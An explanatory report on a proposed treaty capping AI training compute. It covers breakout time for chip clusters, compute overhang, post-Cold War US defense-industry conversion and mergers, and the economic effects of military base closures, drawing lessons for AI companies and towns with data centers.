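Arms controllers measure this danger as breakout time, which is how long an actor that abandons a limit needs to reach the forbidden capability. For AI, part of it is simple arithmetic:

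time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization, which they consider realistic but optimistic, so each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, sixteen chips take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins, and two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24.

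| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A company with 100,000 H100s serving users could therefore exceed the treaty's compute ceiling in an afternoon and reach a hundred times that ceiling in less than two weeks.

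Real training would take longer. The calculation covers only the final run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before it. It assumes that the training data are ready, a skilled team is still available, and the chips have fast enough links. It also assumes that the work divides perfectly among all the chips, which is unrealistic for a three-hour run on 100,000 of them. Finally, it assumes that nobody intervenes, but inspectors might notice a change in power use or network traffic within hours, and a government could then cut off the electricity.

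Other omissions make the calculation too reassuring. A cheater could start from an existing model, which might take far less compute than training a new one. Better algorithms would help too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would let 100,000 chips do in under two days what now takes twelve days. Existing models can also help with the research, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment.

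Breakout time matters because other countries need time to notice and respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A cap that leaves large clusters running on inference cannot provide a margin close to that through hardware alone. It has to rely on inspectors, and on other countries being able to act within days of the inspectors' warning.

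Governments could slow reconversion without giving up inference. If inspectors required slow links between chips, a cheater would have to rewire the data center before training. Gathering chips at fewer sites would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The treaty also allows for built-in controls that could switch chips off remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take two to five years to develop. Each measure makes the chips somewhat more specific to inference, which is desirable under a cap even though it lowers their resale value.

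### Would the chips pile up?

A pause might also create a compute overhang that lets AI capabilities jump when the pause ends. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, defines this overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if allowed, especially by using more training compute. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for five years while factories kept making chips. If developers had ten times as much computing power by the end of the ban, they could immediately attempt training runs ten times as large. Several years of progress might then arrive within months, leaving safety researchers and the public less time to adjust than if there had been no pause.

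Technologies have also spread quickly when their ingredients were already in place. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, recalls that the World Wide Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

Good examples involving a pause are harder to find. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally imposed pause followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but the rapid progress lasted only about two years and did not quite reach the old trend.

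Readers discussing the article on LessWrong suggested the American navy as an example, since it grew enormously after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. Heninger found the data too unreliable to use, and World War II was an obvious alternative explanation for the growth.

Heninger concludes that overhang should not be the default expectation for AI. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because few technologies in the sample had both a deliberate pause and a crucial input that kept improving, so the sample was unlikely to contain many examples of overhang. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog adds that research on the technology itself limits most technologies, whereas the main limit on AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

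However, chips might accumulate more slowly than in the simple story. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so Heninger expects a pause to reduce demand and slow the improvement of chips. This argument is persuasive if data centers go idle. But if they switch to profitable inference, their owners will keep buying chips, all of which could later be used for training. The plans that best preserve the hardware's value therefore carry the greatest risk of overhang.

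Construction time is another limit. Significantly expanding a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the largest data centers take longer. Meta's Hyperion cluster, for instance, has a lead time of four to five years. If the industry shrank during a pause, developers could not rebuild it quickly. A sudden jump could draw only on chips already installed or in storage, and the draft treaty's production limits could keep that stock small.

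Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. If factories produced one million chips a year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at five million, however long the pause continued. It would exceed that only if annual production rose or chips lasted longer. Total computing power could still increase as better chips replaced old ones, which is why the treaty restricts research on faster designs.

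Even with plenty of chips, developers might struggle to use them all at once. Stein-Perlman points out that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Some researchers would have left by then, and Heninger expects them to return more slowly than investors' money. But AI systems now do much of the work in AI research, so a lab may need fewer returning experts than seemed likely in 2023.

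The size of any jump would also depend on how the cap ended. If a court struck it down or a rival broke it, developers could immediately use everything they had accumulated. Stein-Perlman suggests gradually raising a fixed ceiling or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. A gradual increase would let developers and regulators learn from each step, but it would work only if the government could still enforce the ceiling as it rose.

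## Records of US defense companies and their workers

A company that loses its orders has more options than a machine, which can only go to another user. The company can also change what it sells, buy a competitor or shrink. *Defense Companies* (1992), a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment report, lists the options for American arms makers: shrink, export weapons, adapt a product for commercial buyers, sell to civilian agencies, spin off new firms, diversify into other industries, or convert what they had. The agency expected many large contractors to survive, perhaps through brutal downsizing. It expected that many small ones would have to find more commercial customers or go out of business.

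### Shrinking and merging

Some of the cuts were sudden. When the Secretary of Defense canceled the Navy's A-12 attack plane in January 1991, McDonnell Douglas immediately cut 5,000 jobs and General Dynamics 2,000, according to *Defense Companies*.

Contractors cut jobs faster than they lost sales. Powers and Markusen (1999), in *A Just Transition?*, found that sales at nine major contractors fell by 5.7 percent between 1989 and 1997, while employment fell by more than 11 percent. Northrop Grumman's sales fell by 15 percent after inflation and its workforce by 26 percent. Civilian manufacturers had started outsourcing, relocating plants and replacing workers with machines in the 1980s. Arms makers could put off these changes while military budgets were growing, and then made them all at once.

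The Pentagon also wanted fewer defense companies. At a 1993 dinner that became known as the Last Supper, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, reportedly hinted to industry executives that they should reduce capacity, preferably through mergers and sales of divisions. The administration then helped ease antitrust authorities' doubts about such mergers. Wall Street also encouraged these deals, because analysts favored companies that concentrated on one line of business.

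According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors (companies that deal directly with the government and hire others as subcontractors) fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. This much-quoted count comes from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry. Companies outside those five still make weapons, and the Pentagon's list of current suppliers includes the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and the truck maker Oshkosh. The number of suppliers for each type of weapon is a better guide to how much choice the government lost.

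| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Studies have found no strong link between this consolidation and the prices of weapons programs, but the Department of Defense worries that it weakens innovation and leaves the military dependent on a few suppliers.

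General Dynamics shrank more deliberately than most defense companies. In 1990 it had sales of $10.2 billion and made fighters, missiles, rockets, tanks and submarines. By 1994 it had sold its missile operations to Hughes, its fighter plant to Lockheed and its space division to Martin Marietta, and it returned much of the proceeds to shareholders. It kept the tanks and submarines, which had almost no civilian market. By selling specialized assets to other defense companies, it recovered their value without converting them to civilian use.

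Shareholders in other companies did well too. Powers and Markusen report that most defense firms involved in mergers and divestitures significantly outperformed the S&P 500 in the first seven years of the 1990s. But they found little evidence that the mergers had closed production lines or reduced capacity. Some mergers ended conversion work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defense Conversion* gives the examples of Grumman on Long Island, which Northrop bought, and Librascope in Los Angeles, which Loral bought.

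### Who paid for the mergers

In July 1993 the Pentagon announced that it would help pay for restructuring after a merger, including the cost of laying off workers, closing facilities and moving equipment. A contracting officer first had to find that the merger would probably lower the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical capability. The Pentagon had always paid its share of such costs when a single contractor reorganized itself, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring*. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs for Congress.) But paying companies to combine was much more controversial, partly because little of the money reached the people who lost their jobs. Of the $775 million the Pentagon expected to pay for five early mergers, about a tenth was for severance pay and services to workers.

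Congress tightened the rules twice. From 1994, a senior official had to certify that audited cost data supported the projected savings. GAO found in August 1995 that the Pentagon's payment regulations were inconsistent with the legislation (GAO, 1996). For mergers after September 1996, the projected savings had to be at least twice the costs, or just exceed them if the merger preserved a critical capability. Companies still use this rule. In 2018, Lockheed Martin asked for $212 million toward the cost of absorbing the helicopter maker Sikorsky, according to IndustryWeek's *Lockheed Wants Pentagon to Help Pay Its Costs to Absorb Sikorsky* (2018).

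GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) covers seven mergers on which the Pentagon had spent $315 million and, by its own estimate, saved $2.5 billion. More than half of the estimated savings came from the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta.

But nobody could show how much of this was due to the mergers. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at one division in 1995, although Lockheed had already forecast that the division would lose 849 people that year. GAO calculated that this overlap might have inflated the savings by $170 million. It confirmed that restructuring had lowered companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but could not trace the effect on the price of any particular contract. Powers and Markusen cite an earlier and much gloomier GAO estimate, from April 1997, that the savings were only 15 to 25 percent of what companies had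 promised.

The government also lost money through slow paperwork. On average, a contractor's prices did not reflect the savings from a merger until 21 months after the merger was announced. In the meantime, the Pentagon awarded these contractors more than 600 fixed-price contracts or modifications, worth about $3.9 billion. A reopener clause, which lets the government reduce a fixed price later, recovered $1.8 million on a $48.5 million howitzer contract, but contracting officers rarely included one.

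### Selling weapons abroad

Companies could also keep making weapons and find new buyers for them. The US government encouraged this, spending $7.8 billion in 1996–97 to promote foreign arms sales, partly through grants and subsidized loans to the buyers. The American share of the international arms market rose from about a quarter to about half between 1985 and 1995. But the market shrank by more than half, so by these figures American sales did not grow.

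Exports helped profits more than jobs. Foreign governments often demanded offsets, which meant making some or all of the weapon in their own country or selling unrelated goods to the United States in return. Powers and Markusen report that offsets rose from 35 percent of the value of military export contracts in 1993 to 80 percent a few years later. European buyers often required that their own workers build the entire product. Unions that had supported exports to save their members' jobs were disappointed.

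### Why civilian products failed

Goldman and Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, conclude from the historical record that converting individual plants has generally failed. Contractors' habits were part of the problem. On many contracts the Pentagon reimbursed a company's allowable costs and added a fee, so an engineer could improve a radar at the customer's expense. A commercial manufacturer usually has to absorb its own cost overruns. Cold War contractors competed more on engineering skill than on cost, and they made elaborate products in short runs. With one main customer, they had little need for dealers, advertising or a repair network. The Economic Policy Institute (1992) argued that their planning, production and marketing had become less and less suited to civilian markets.

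Boeing's attempt to build streetcars is an example from an earlier drawdown. As orders for the Vietnam War dried up, its helicopter division designed a streetcar for Boston and San Francisco that federal officials hoped would become a national standard. The first cars entered service in Boston in 1976. They derailed on tight curves, their complicated doors jammed, and the air conditioners under the floor sucked in dirt from the tracks. Boston refused to accept dozens of the cars it had ordered, and Boeing soon left the business. Boeing was good at building a complex vehicle to a specification, but a transit agency mainly needs a car that ordinary mechanics can keep running every day for decades.

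Governments could have tried to create civilian markets that suited the contractors better. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993) examined electric cars, computerized highways and high-speed trains as new national projects, along with civilian research at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It concluded that the transport projects were unlikely to create nearly enough jobs at the right time and in the right places, and that defense engineers' skills would only partly suit them. The government moved less than half of the $12.7 billion it saved each year on military research into civilian research.

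### Plants that already did both

Many experts concluded that military and commercial production were separate. Markusen and Joel Yudken wrote in 1992 of a "wall of separation" between them. Maryellen Kelley and Todd Watkins could find no rigorous comparison of military and commercial manufacturers since 1962, and noted that earlier analyses had focused on the largest contractors.

In *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?*, Kelley and Watkins (1998) use a 1991 survey of 973 plants in 21 industries that do a lot of precision metal cutting, including makers of engines, aircraft parts, missiles and measuring instruments. They sampled plants at random within five size classes, and the response rate was 91 percent. They estimate that almost half of the plants in these industries did some defense work. Among those that did, the median plant made only 15 percent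 of its sales to federal defense agencies or their prime contractors, and 80 percent sold more than half of their output to commercial customers.

These figures would be misleading if a few large military plants did most of the defense work, so the researchers also added up the value of the goods. More than half of the defense work, by value, came from plants that sold mainly to civilians. Less than a third came from plants that sold 80 percent or more of their output to the military.

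They visited some of the plants to check that military and commercial production really were mixed. Electroid, a New Jersey company with about 100 employees, made brakes and clutches for photocopiers, packaging machines, the Apache helicopter and the M1 tank. Its workers could use the same equipment to make a military part one hour and an industrial machinery part the next. Parts for military, aerospace and nuclear customers went into blue bins and everything else into tan ones, mainly to remind workers to follow the stricter written instructions.

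Kelley and Watkins first published their results in *Science* in April 1995. They concluded that the 1980s buildup had left many manufacturers well placed to sell customized durable goods to civilians, according to MIT News' *Study finds defense contractors adjust readily to changes*.

This is compatible with Boeing's failure because most of the surveyed plants made parts. Prime contractors mainly do final assembly, and subcontracts make up 60 to 70 percent or more of their costs. A brake can go into a tank or a packaging machine, but only militaries buy finished tanks. The survey also left out tanks, shipbuilding, electronics, communications equipment and computers. The industries it covered supplied only about half of the durable goods the military bought, and Kelley and Watkins decline to generalize to the other half.

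The mixed plants in the survey also had an easier task than conversion. A plant that already sells brakes to commercial customers has a product they want at a price they will pay, so it only needs more orders, whereas Boeing had to start from nothing with its streetcar. Most of the defense job losses came after 1991, so the survey could not show whether the mixed plants would replace the military orders they lost.

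Evidence from California suggests that many did not find this easy. In *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vernez, Dardia and colleagues (1996) found that small electronics and materials suppliers generally replaced lost revenue better than machine shops and aircraft-parts firms did. This counts against the more optimistic reading of the survey, because machine shops have some of the most adaptable equipment in the industry. Perhaps they did worse because too many other shops could do the same work. Most of the suppliers had downsized, though their managers believed they could return to peak production within a few months.

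### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Technology Reinvestment Project was the Clinton administration's main program for bringing defense and commercial industry together. The White House's *Technology Reinvestment Project* lists the program's official aims as supporting industry-led research with both military and civilian uses, getting defense and commercial firms to work together, and building an integrated industrial base. Congress appropriated $927 million for such dual-use research in 1993, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993).

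In the Technology Reinvestment Project, company-led teams competed for awards and had to pay part of the cost themselves. GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995) notes that these conditions set the project apart from the Pentagon's other dual-use programs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran three annual competitions and awarded nearly $1 billion, some of it to 133 projects developing new technology.

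Hi-Shear, a California company that made explosive cartridges for aircraft ejector seats, used similar cartridges to power a cutter for freeing people from wrecked cars. The cutter was 70 percent lighter than the hydraulic Jaws of Life. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Hi-Shear had spent $530,000 of government money and $1.2 million of its own, hired ten people and shipped 100 cutters. The company then tried to make a matching tool for spreading metal, but the cartridges were not powerful enough.

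The cutter was a success, but even a billion dollars spent on equally successful projects would have replaced few of the lost jobs. If every $530,000 of public money had created ten jobs, the whole program would have created about 19,000, compared with the about 1.4 million that the defense industry lost.

A later Pentagon study of 112 of the technology projects found that the program had been beneficial at several levels, according to SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy. That is mildly encouraging, but the Pentagon was assessing its own program, and many projects were still in progress. Powers and Markusen are much more critical, arguing that in practice the program concentrated on getting commercial technology into weapons and that its administrators were indifferent or even hostile to making jobs a goal.

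The administration had promised innovation, competitiveness, better weapons and an easier conversion all at once. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that these high hopes won the project quick approval from Congress but then became a burden. Critics such as Senator Ted Stevens, who called the project a waste of defense money on nondefense work, gained influence when Republicans took control of Congress in 1995. Putting more emphasis on military needs did not save the project. The last competition was in fiscal year 1995, and in January 1997 the Pentagon announced two smaller replacements, according to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* (1997).

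### What happened to the workers

Displaced workers in the defense industry got a very small share of the conversion budget. Between 1993 and 1997 the federal government set aside $159 million to retrain and re-employ them, or about $114 for each job lost. Former soldiers and civilian Pentagon staff got $3.4 billion. Industry workers could also use unemployment insurance and general programs for displaced workers, but local agencies often lacked the money or staff to help experienced engineers and machinists.

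It was unclear whether these workers needed special help. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* tested the assumption that aerospace workers had suffered more than workers in comparable industries. Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues (1996) summarize this research in *Defense Cutbacks*, along with work on small suppliers and towns near closed bases in California. A related article, *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers*, uses administrative records to compare aerospace workers with other durable goods workers in the state. Some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but overall their experiences did not differ appreciably from those of the comparison group.

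The comparison group is important because California was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, and looking at aerospace workers alone would have made losses caused by the recession seem to come from defense cuts. But the defense cuts probably hurt the comparison group too. If almost half of American metalworking plants did some defense work, many of the other durable-goods workers must have depended partly on military orders. The result is therefore decent evidence against a special program for one industry, but much weaker evidence that the defense cuts did little harm.

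In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, Schoeni and Dardia (1997) followed 833,004 workers from 1989 to 1994 and estimated that displaced workers in California lost 17 to 25 percent of their earnings in the long run. The losses depended on the state of the economy at the time, the size of the firm, the industry of the new job and whether the worker lost that job as well.

Laid-off aerospace engineers did surprisingly badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* describes a study that used unemployment records to track laid-off aerospace workers. It found that 41 percent of engineers and 42 percent of workers over 55 experienced long-term joblessness, defined as 27 weeks. The study looked for new jobs only at California companies, so it would have missed people who found work in other states. Thomas and Ong (2002) also found in *Barriers to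 Rehiring of Displaced Workers* that California's displaced aerospace engineers had long spells of unemployment and earned less in their new jobs.

A likely reason is that so many people with similar skills were looking for work in the same place. The Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs between 1988 and 1994, or 45 percent of its total.

Powers and Markusen estimate that most US workers displaced from defense industries between 1987 and 1997 ended up with lower pay, and that a sizable minority lost at least half their earnings. Their estimate is less reliable than the California figures because they had no national sample and worked from case studies and interviews.

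### AI companies that already have customers

An AI company that sells inference is more like Electroid than like Boeing's streetcar business. Its chips can run an experiment one hour and serve a customer the next, and the company already has prices, salespeople and users. Arms makers' failures in unfamiliar markets are therefore a poor guide to how it would fare under a cap.

The machine shops are a better guide, because they had suitable equipment and still struggled to replace lost orders. Under a cap, all AI companies would be looking for more inference customers at once. Those with the fewest customers or the most debt would probably look for a buyer. A regulator might welcome mergers because a few companies are easier to audit than many. But each remaining company would control more chips and so have a shorter breakout time.

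AI companies would also look for customers abroad, whom they can serve without exporting chips. Foreign governments might still insist on data centers in their own countries, as they insisted on building their own weapons. That would spread the hardware across more places for inspectors to reach.

The Pentagon could compensate contractors for merger costs by adding them to the price of its contracts. A government could not compensate AI companies this way because most of their revenue comes from other customers. It would need a separate budget and would have to defend it every year. The Technology Reinvestment Project, which depended on annual funding, lasted for three competitions.

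The suppliers were confident that they could return to peak production within months, which was good for the Pentagon because it might need them again. An AI company that adapted this well to a cap would be a concern, because it could resume frontier training just as readily.

Companies that adapted badly to a cap would lay people off, and many of the layoffs would probably happen in the San Francisco Bay Area within a few months of each other. Being highly skilled might not protect AI researchers, since the aerospace engineers laid off in Los Angeles were highly skilled too.

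## Statistical studies of closed military bases

Unlike a laid-off engineer, a town that loses its main employer can't move to find a new one. Closed military bases provide the best evidence on how such towns fare. The US government closed many bases within a few years, so economists could compare places that lost a base with similar places that did not.

### How Congress agreed to close bases

The Pentagon closed no major bases in the decade before 1988, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Closing Military Bases* (1996). A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress of every planned closure and to report on the strategic, environmental and local economic consequences. Congress had also refused to fund some closures in the early 1970s. A town's representatives would fight hard to keep its base, but nobody pushed as hard to close it because the savings for any one taxpayer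 were tiny.

In 1988 Congress handed the choice to an independent, bipartisan commission. The base realignment and closure process, or BRAC, had further rounds in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. (Realignment means moving units or functions from one base to another.) After the first round it worked as follows:

1. The Secretary of Defense proposed a list of bases, giving priority to military value.
2. The commission reviewed the list and could change it.
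3. The President accepted or rejected the whole list.
4. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list.

Members of Congress could still vote against the list and tell their voters so. But they could not save an individual base by trading votes with colleagues, and most had no major base on the list to defend. If Congress did nothing, the bases now closed, whereas before 1988 inaction had kept them open.

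The first four rounds produced 97 major closures and hundreds of smaller actions, and cut the Pentagon's domestic infrastructure by about a fifth, according to GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005). Local arguments still had some influence. In 2005 the commission took the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, off the list, partly because closing it would harm the local economy.

The Pentagon had six years to close the bases on each list. It offered the land first to its own services and other federal agencies, then to state and local authorities, which could often get it cheaply or free for airports, schools, parks or job creation. The Pentagon could also lease contaminated land before finishing the cleanup.

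### Jobs lost per soldier

The earliest of the main studies, *The Effects of Military Base Closures on Local Communities* (Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues, 1996), examined three California communities next to bases that closed in the early 1990s. It compared changes in population, school enrollment, unemployment, retail sales, city revenues and house prices with forecasts, with changes in similar communities that had kept their bases, and with changes in other communities in the same county. The closures had noticeable effects, but they were milder than predicted, fairly localized, and partly offset by other economic factors. Three bases are too few for a reliable estimate of jobs lost per soldier, and the study covers only the first years after closure.

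*Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 1999) used county data on US closures from 1971 to 1994. It estimated multipliers, which are a county's total job losses divided by the jobs that left with the base. A multiplier of 1 means the county lost only the base's own jobs, and a multiplier of 2 means it lost another job, for example in a shop or restaurant, for each one lost at the base. Most estimates were below 1, so other employers must have made up for part of the loss. Income per person changed little on average.

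Their data miss most of the closures after the Cold War, because by April 1996 the Pentagon had closed only 48 of the 97 major bases it had listed for closure. The way bases were chosen may also have made closures look less harmful than they would be elsewhere. Closing a base saves more money where land and labor are expensive, and such places are often growing fast enough to replace the lost jobs. If the base-closure commission also spares the towns that depend most on their bases, the towns that lose one will be unusually resilient.

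Zou (2018), in *The Local Economic Impacts of Military Personnel*, addressed this problem in two steps, using the cuts in military personnel between 1988 and 2000. Zou first compared each county that had a major base with a weighted mix of counties that had none, choosing the weights so that the mix had a similar history before the cuts. The weighting was needed because counties with major bases had been growing unusually fast. Their private employment rose by 22 percent between 1980 and 1987, compared with 11 percent elsewhere. Zou then predicted each county's cut from its earlier military presence and the size of the nationwide cut, and used only the predicted part of the cut, which does not depend on how the local economy was doing when the Pentagon chose where to cut.

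Zou's result was much less reassuring. *Foreign Troops, Local Economies* (Kochems and Schmidhäuser, 2026) reports it as 1.2 local civilian jobs lost for each soldier withdrawn. Including the soldier's own job, this is a multiplier of about 2.2 in Hooker and Knetter's terms.

Zou also found that the population adjusted quickly, mainly because fewer people moved in. Wages therefore changed little, but rents fell a lot, so landlords bore much of the cost. A county could lose many jobs without a comparable rise in unemployment. The county figures don't track individual workers, some of whom may have left the county.

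Komarek and Wagner (2021), in *Local Fiscal Adjustments from Depopulation*, used the same approach to study local government budgets. Total revenue and spending fell along with the population, and the amounts per resident hardly changed.

The American withdrawal from Germany came closer to a controlled experiment, because the Pentagon chose the bases mainly on military grounds and German towns learned of the closures from public announcements. About 200,000 US soldiers, some 80 percent of those in Germany, left within about five years. Kochems and Schmidhäuser compared the affected municipalities with a weighted mix of others, leaving out any within 15 kilometers in case the losses had spread. Full-time employment fell by 7.1 percent, and the effect was still 4.8 percent after ten years. The full effect took about five years to appear.

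Each soldier's departure from Germany eliminated 0.53 full-time civilian jobs. About 39 percent of those jobs were on the bases, so other local employers lost roughly 0.3 jobs per soldier. Kochems and Schmidhäuser attribute the difference between their estimate and Zou's to foreign troops' weaker ties to the local economy. American soldiers in Germany did only 28 percent of their spending off base.

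The municipalities' revenue fell by 9 percent. They cut spending by about as much and raised property taxes. Unlike in the United States, the official population did not fall noticeably, so there was less public money per resident. Kochems and Schmidhäuser had no data on housing, so they could not tell whether falling rents offset some of the loss to residents.

The people the US military had employed lost the most. In the year of the layoff, their chance of having a job fell by about 50 percentage points compared with similar workers. Fifteen years later, they were about 20 points less likely to be employed, and their daily wages were 9.2 percent lower. Women, older workers and people in weak regional economies did worst.

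*Bye Bye, G.I.* (aus dem Moore and Spitz-Oener, 2012), an earlier study of the same withdrawal, used larger districts. It also found fewer private-sector jobs and more unemployment, but no clear effect on wages or migration. When the German military reduced its own bases between 2003 and 2007, the effect on nearby communities was marginal.

| Study | Closures or cuts | Job losses | Main weakness |
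|---|---|---|---|
| Dardia and colleagues | Three California bases, early 1990s | Smaller than forecast | Few bases, short period |
| Hooker and Knetter | US bases, 1971–94 | Mostly below 1 per base job, counting the base job itself | Misses most post-Cold War closures |
| Zou | US military personnel, 1988–2000 | 1.2 civilian jobs per soldier | Does not follow individual workers |
| Kochems and Schmidhäuser | US bases in Germany, 1990s | 0.53 full-time civilian jobs per soldier | Foreign troops had weaker local ties |

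### Why the forecasts were too high

Before a closure, forecasters usually multiplied the number of jobs at the base by a large number to account for lost spending in the town. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) points out that a smaller multiplier gives a much smaller total loss. For a base with 5,000 jobs, a multiplier of 2.5 predicts a loss of 12,500 jobs, while a multiplier of 1 predicts a loss of 5,000. Towns lobbying to keep their bases also had little reason to question a high forecast.

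Military bases bought less from local businesses than their budgets would suggest. Ted Bradshaw, who studied the closure of Castle Air Force Base in California, found that even an open base had weak links to the local economy. UC Davis' *Economic Woes of Base Closures Overstated, Study Says* reports that the closure did less harm because military retirees who had shopped at the base store switched to private shops, cleanup work replaced some of the construction work, and affordable housing became available.

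Unlike factory workers, soldiers also leave town when their workplace closes. Losing an infantry division therefore leaves a town mostly with empty housing, rather than the thousands of new job seekers it would have after a car plant closed. The strong American economy of the late 1990s helped too.

Forecasts of serious harm were more justified for small towns with few other employers. The Congressional Research Service warns that effects may be more severe in communities that were already declining. Of 83 American counties with base closings, a third did not regain as many civilian jobs as they had lost. Rural counties that lost a base grew more slowly than the average rural county.

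### Jobs, land and money

Federal auditors counted how many lost civilian jobs the affected communities had replaced on the former bases. *Closing Military Bases* reports that the communities had replaced 18,300 of 88,400 jobs, or 21 percent, by August 1996. GAO reports that they had replaced 92,921 of 129,649, or 72 percent, by October 2003.

These counts leave out soldiers' jobs, so they measure only how well a town replaced a base's civilian jobs. They also do not show how many of the new jobs would have existed anyway. An employer who moved onto a former base from across town would add to the total without adding any jobs to the region.

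GAO also found that 43 of 62 affected communities had unemployment at or below the national average in the first seven months of 2004. This is weak evidence that the closures did little harm, because counties with bases had been doing better than others before the closures. Merced County, where Castle stood, had 15.8 percent unemployment. Its case shows that a place can still be in serious trouble after a milder loss than expected, although it does not prove that the closure was the cause.

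Reusing the land took a long time. The first four rounds of base closures left the Pentagon with about 504,000 acres it did not need. By September 2004 it had transferred 72 percent of that land, and 90 percent was in reuse if leased land is included. But some of that reuse created hardly any jobs, such as the transfer of almost 58,000 acres of a California Army depot for conservation.

Environmental cleanup caused most of the remaining delays. The Pentagon had spent $8.3 billion on it by 2003 and expected to spend another $3.6 billion. Land sales brought in about $595 million instead of the planned $4.7 billion, mainly because Congress decided to help the towns by giving them land cheaply.

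Even so, the closures saved money. GAO estimates net savings of $28.9 billion from the first four rounds through 2003, and about $7 billion a year after that. The estimates are rough because the military services did not update them regularly. They also leave out $1.9 billion in federal aid for redevelopment, but the closures would still show net savings if it were included.

The 2005 round was much less successful financially. Its up-front costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, according to the construction magazine ENR. Construction accounted for 80 percent of the increase, mainly because the Pentagon enlarged its projects. Construction in all four earlier rounds had cost only about $7 billion. Expected savings over 20 years fell from $36 billion to $9.9 billion, and GAO calculated that the Pentagon would not recover its up-front costs until 2018. Closing a base saves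 money fairly reliably, but moving its work can require expensive new buildings elsewhere.

### Sacramento and Fort Ord

The 1991 round closed the Sacramento Army Depot and Fort Ord, a much larger Army base on California's Monterey Bay. Within about five years, Sacramento had arranged for the computer maker Packard Bell to move its manufacturing into the depot. Local officials expected at least 2,500 jobs. Relying on one company is risky, but it put the buildings to use quickly.

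Fort Ord had nearly 15,000 military and 7,000 civilian employees. In 1991 the mayor of neighboring Marina called the city a one-company town, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S.D., Military Leaders Praise Base Decision*, and residents feared it might lose half its population of 26,000. The Army moved the base's infantry division to Washington State. It left behind about 28,000 acres and, according to KQED, nearly 6,000 buildings.

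Some reuse came fairly soon: a state university opened on the site, and developers refurbished military homes and built new ones. But redevelopment had slowed by the time Almanzan reported on the site for the radio station KAZU. Developers had predicted 3,000 new homes between 2008 and 2012 and had built none of them.

A manufacturer wanted Sacramento's buildings, which suited its needs. Redeveloping Fort Ord meant attracting many users, dividing the land among several local governments, and waiting for the housing market to recover. Fort Ord also had unexploded ammunition in the ground, and in 2004 the Army still expected to spend about $266 million clearing it from 4,500 acres.

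### Towns with data centers

A data center employs far fewer people than a large base. When Meta announced its Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2024, it expected about 500 permanent jobs. Even if each of those jobs supported another 1.2, as Zou found for soldiers, closing the site would eliminate about 1,100 jobs. Fort Ord had 22,000 jobs before counting any effect on local businesses. Building Hyperion was expected to require up to 5,000 workers at its peak, so a cap that stopped new construction might hurt construction workers more than data center staff.

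The greater danger is to local budgets. In 2024 Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that data centers supplied as much as 31 percent of local revenue in places where the industry was well established. German municipalities made painful cuts after losing 9 percent of their revenue. A cap could reduce revenue in counties that tax computers as well as buildings, even if every data center stayed open, because owners would have less reason to replace old chips with expensive new ones.

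The town would still have the building and its power connection, both of which outlast several generations of chips. Like a military runway, the connection cannot be moved but is valuable if somebody nearby needs it. In the first two BRAC rounds, airports accounted for 43 percent of the land that state and local authorities planned to take over. Unlike some former bases, a data center would not need to be cleared of unexploded shells before reuse, and a factory or an ordinary cloud company might want its power supply.

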